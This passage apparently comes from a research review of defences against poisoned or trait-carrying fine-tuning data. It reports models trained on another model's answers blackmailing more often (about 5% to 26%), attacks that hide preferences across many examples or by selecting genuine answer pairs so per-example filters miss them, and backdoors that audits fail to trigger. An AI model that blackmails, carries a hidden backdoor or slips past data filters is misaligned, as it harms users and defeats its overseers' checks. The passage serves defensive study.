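In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy (2026) found the same pattern with openly available models. Training on another model's answers raised the rate of blackmail from about 5% to 26%. Deleting the 4% of prompts that involved role-play left the rate at 26%, but replacing the answers to those prompts lowered it to 9%. In a separate test on expressions of distress, combining the verdicts of several judging passes removed twice as many examples as one pass but hardly changed the result.

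Deleting answers leaves the model to generalize from the rest, which carry milder versions of the trait, while replacing them shows the model what to do instead. Replacement could also help against poisoned answers. Rewriting a poisoned answer preserves most of its content, but a trusted model that sees only the prompt would write a new answer without that content. The clean twin dataset used to test Phantom Transfer is of this kind, and training on it produced almost no preference. However, the defender would have to trust the replacement model and would lose any human expertise or better reasoning in the original answers.

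### Looking beyond single examples

Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* that filters judging one example at a time cannot reliably stop attacks that hide information in harmless variations across many answers. Draganov and colleagues report that a judge caught all 1,035 poisoned examples in each of two reconstructed versions of such attacks, without flagging any clean ones. But they had given the judge the code that the attack used, which a real defender would not have.

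Some attacks work only by selecting examples, without altering any. In one method that Feng and colleagues studied, the attacker chooses pairs of better and worse answers from an existing dataset that together favour a hidden preference. Each pair is genuine, so a filter that checks whether individual examples resemble normal data has no basis for rejecting it.

A defender can look for such patterns in the dataset as a whole. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents SALVE, a method that searches for a written instruction reflecting the trait hidden in a dataset. SALVE recovered relevant instructions from pairs chosen in this way. A defender could use the result to decide whether to trust the dataset, even without knowing which pairs to remove.

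Davies and colleagues likewise recommend defences that consider many examples together. Draganov and colleagues recommend audits, checks of the model's internals, and records of where data came from. In their own audits, asking models directly about their preferences raised suspicion in every test of the ordinary attack, but also in 30% of tests of an unpoisoned model. This worked much less well on models with the backdoor, since an auditor who doesn't know the trigger may never activate it.
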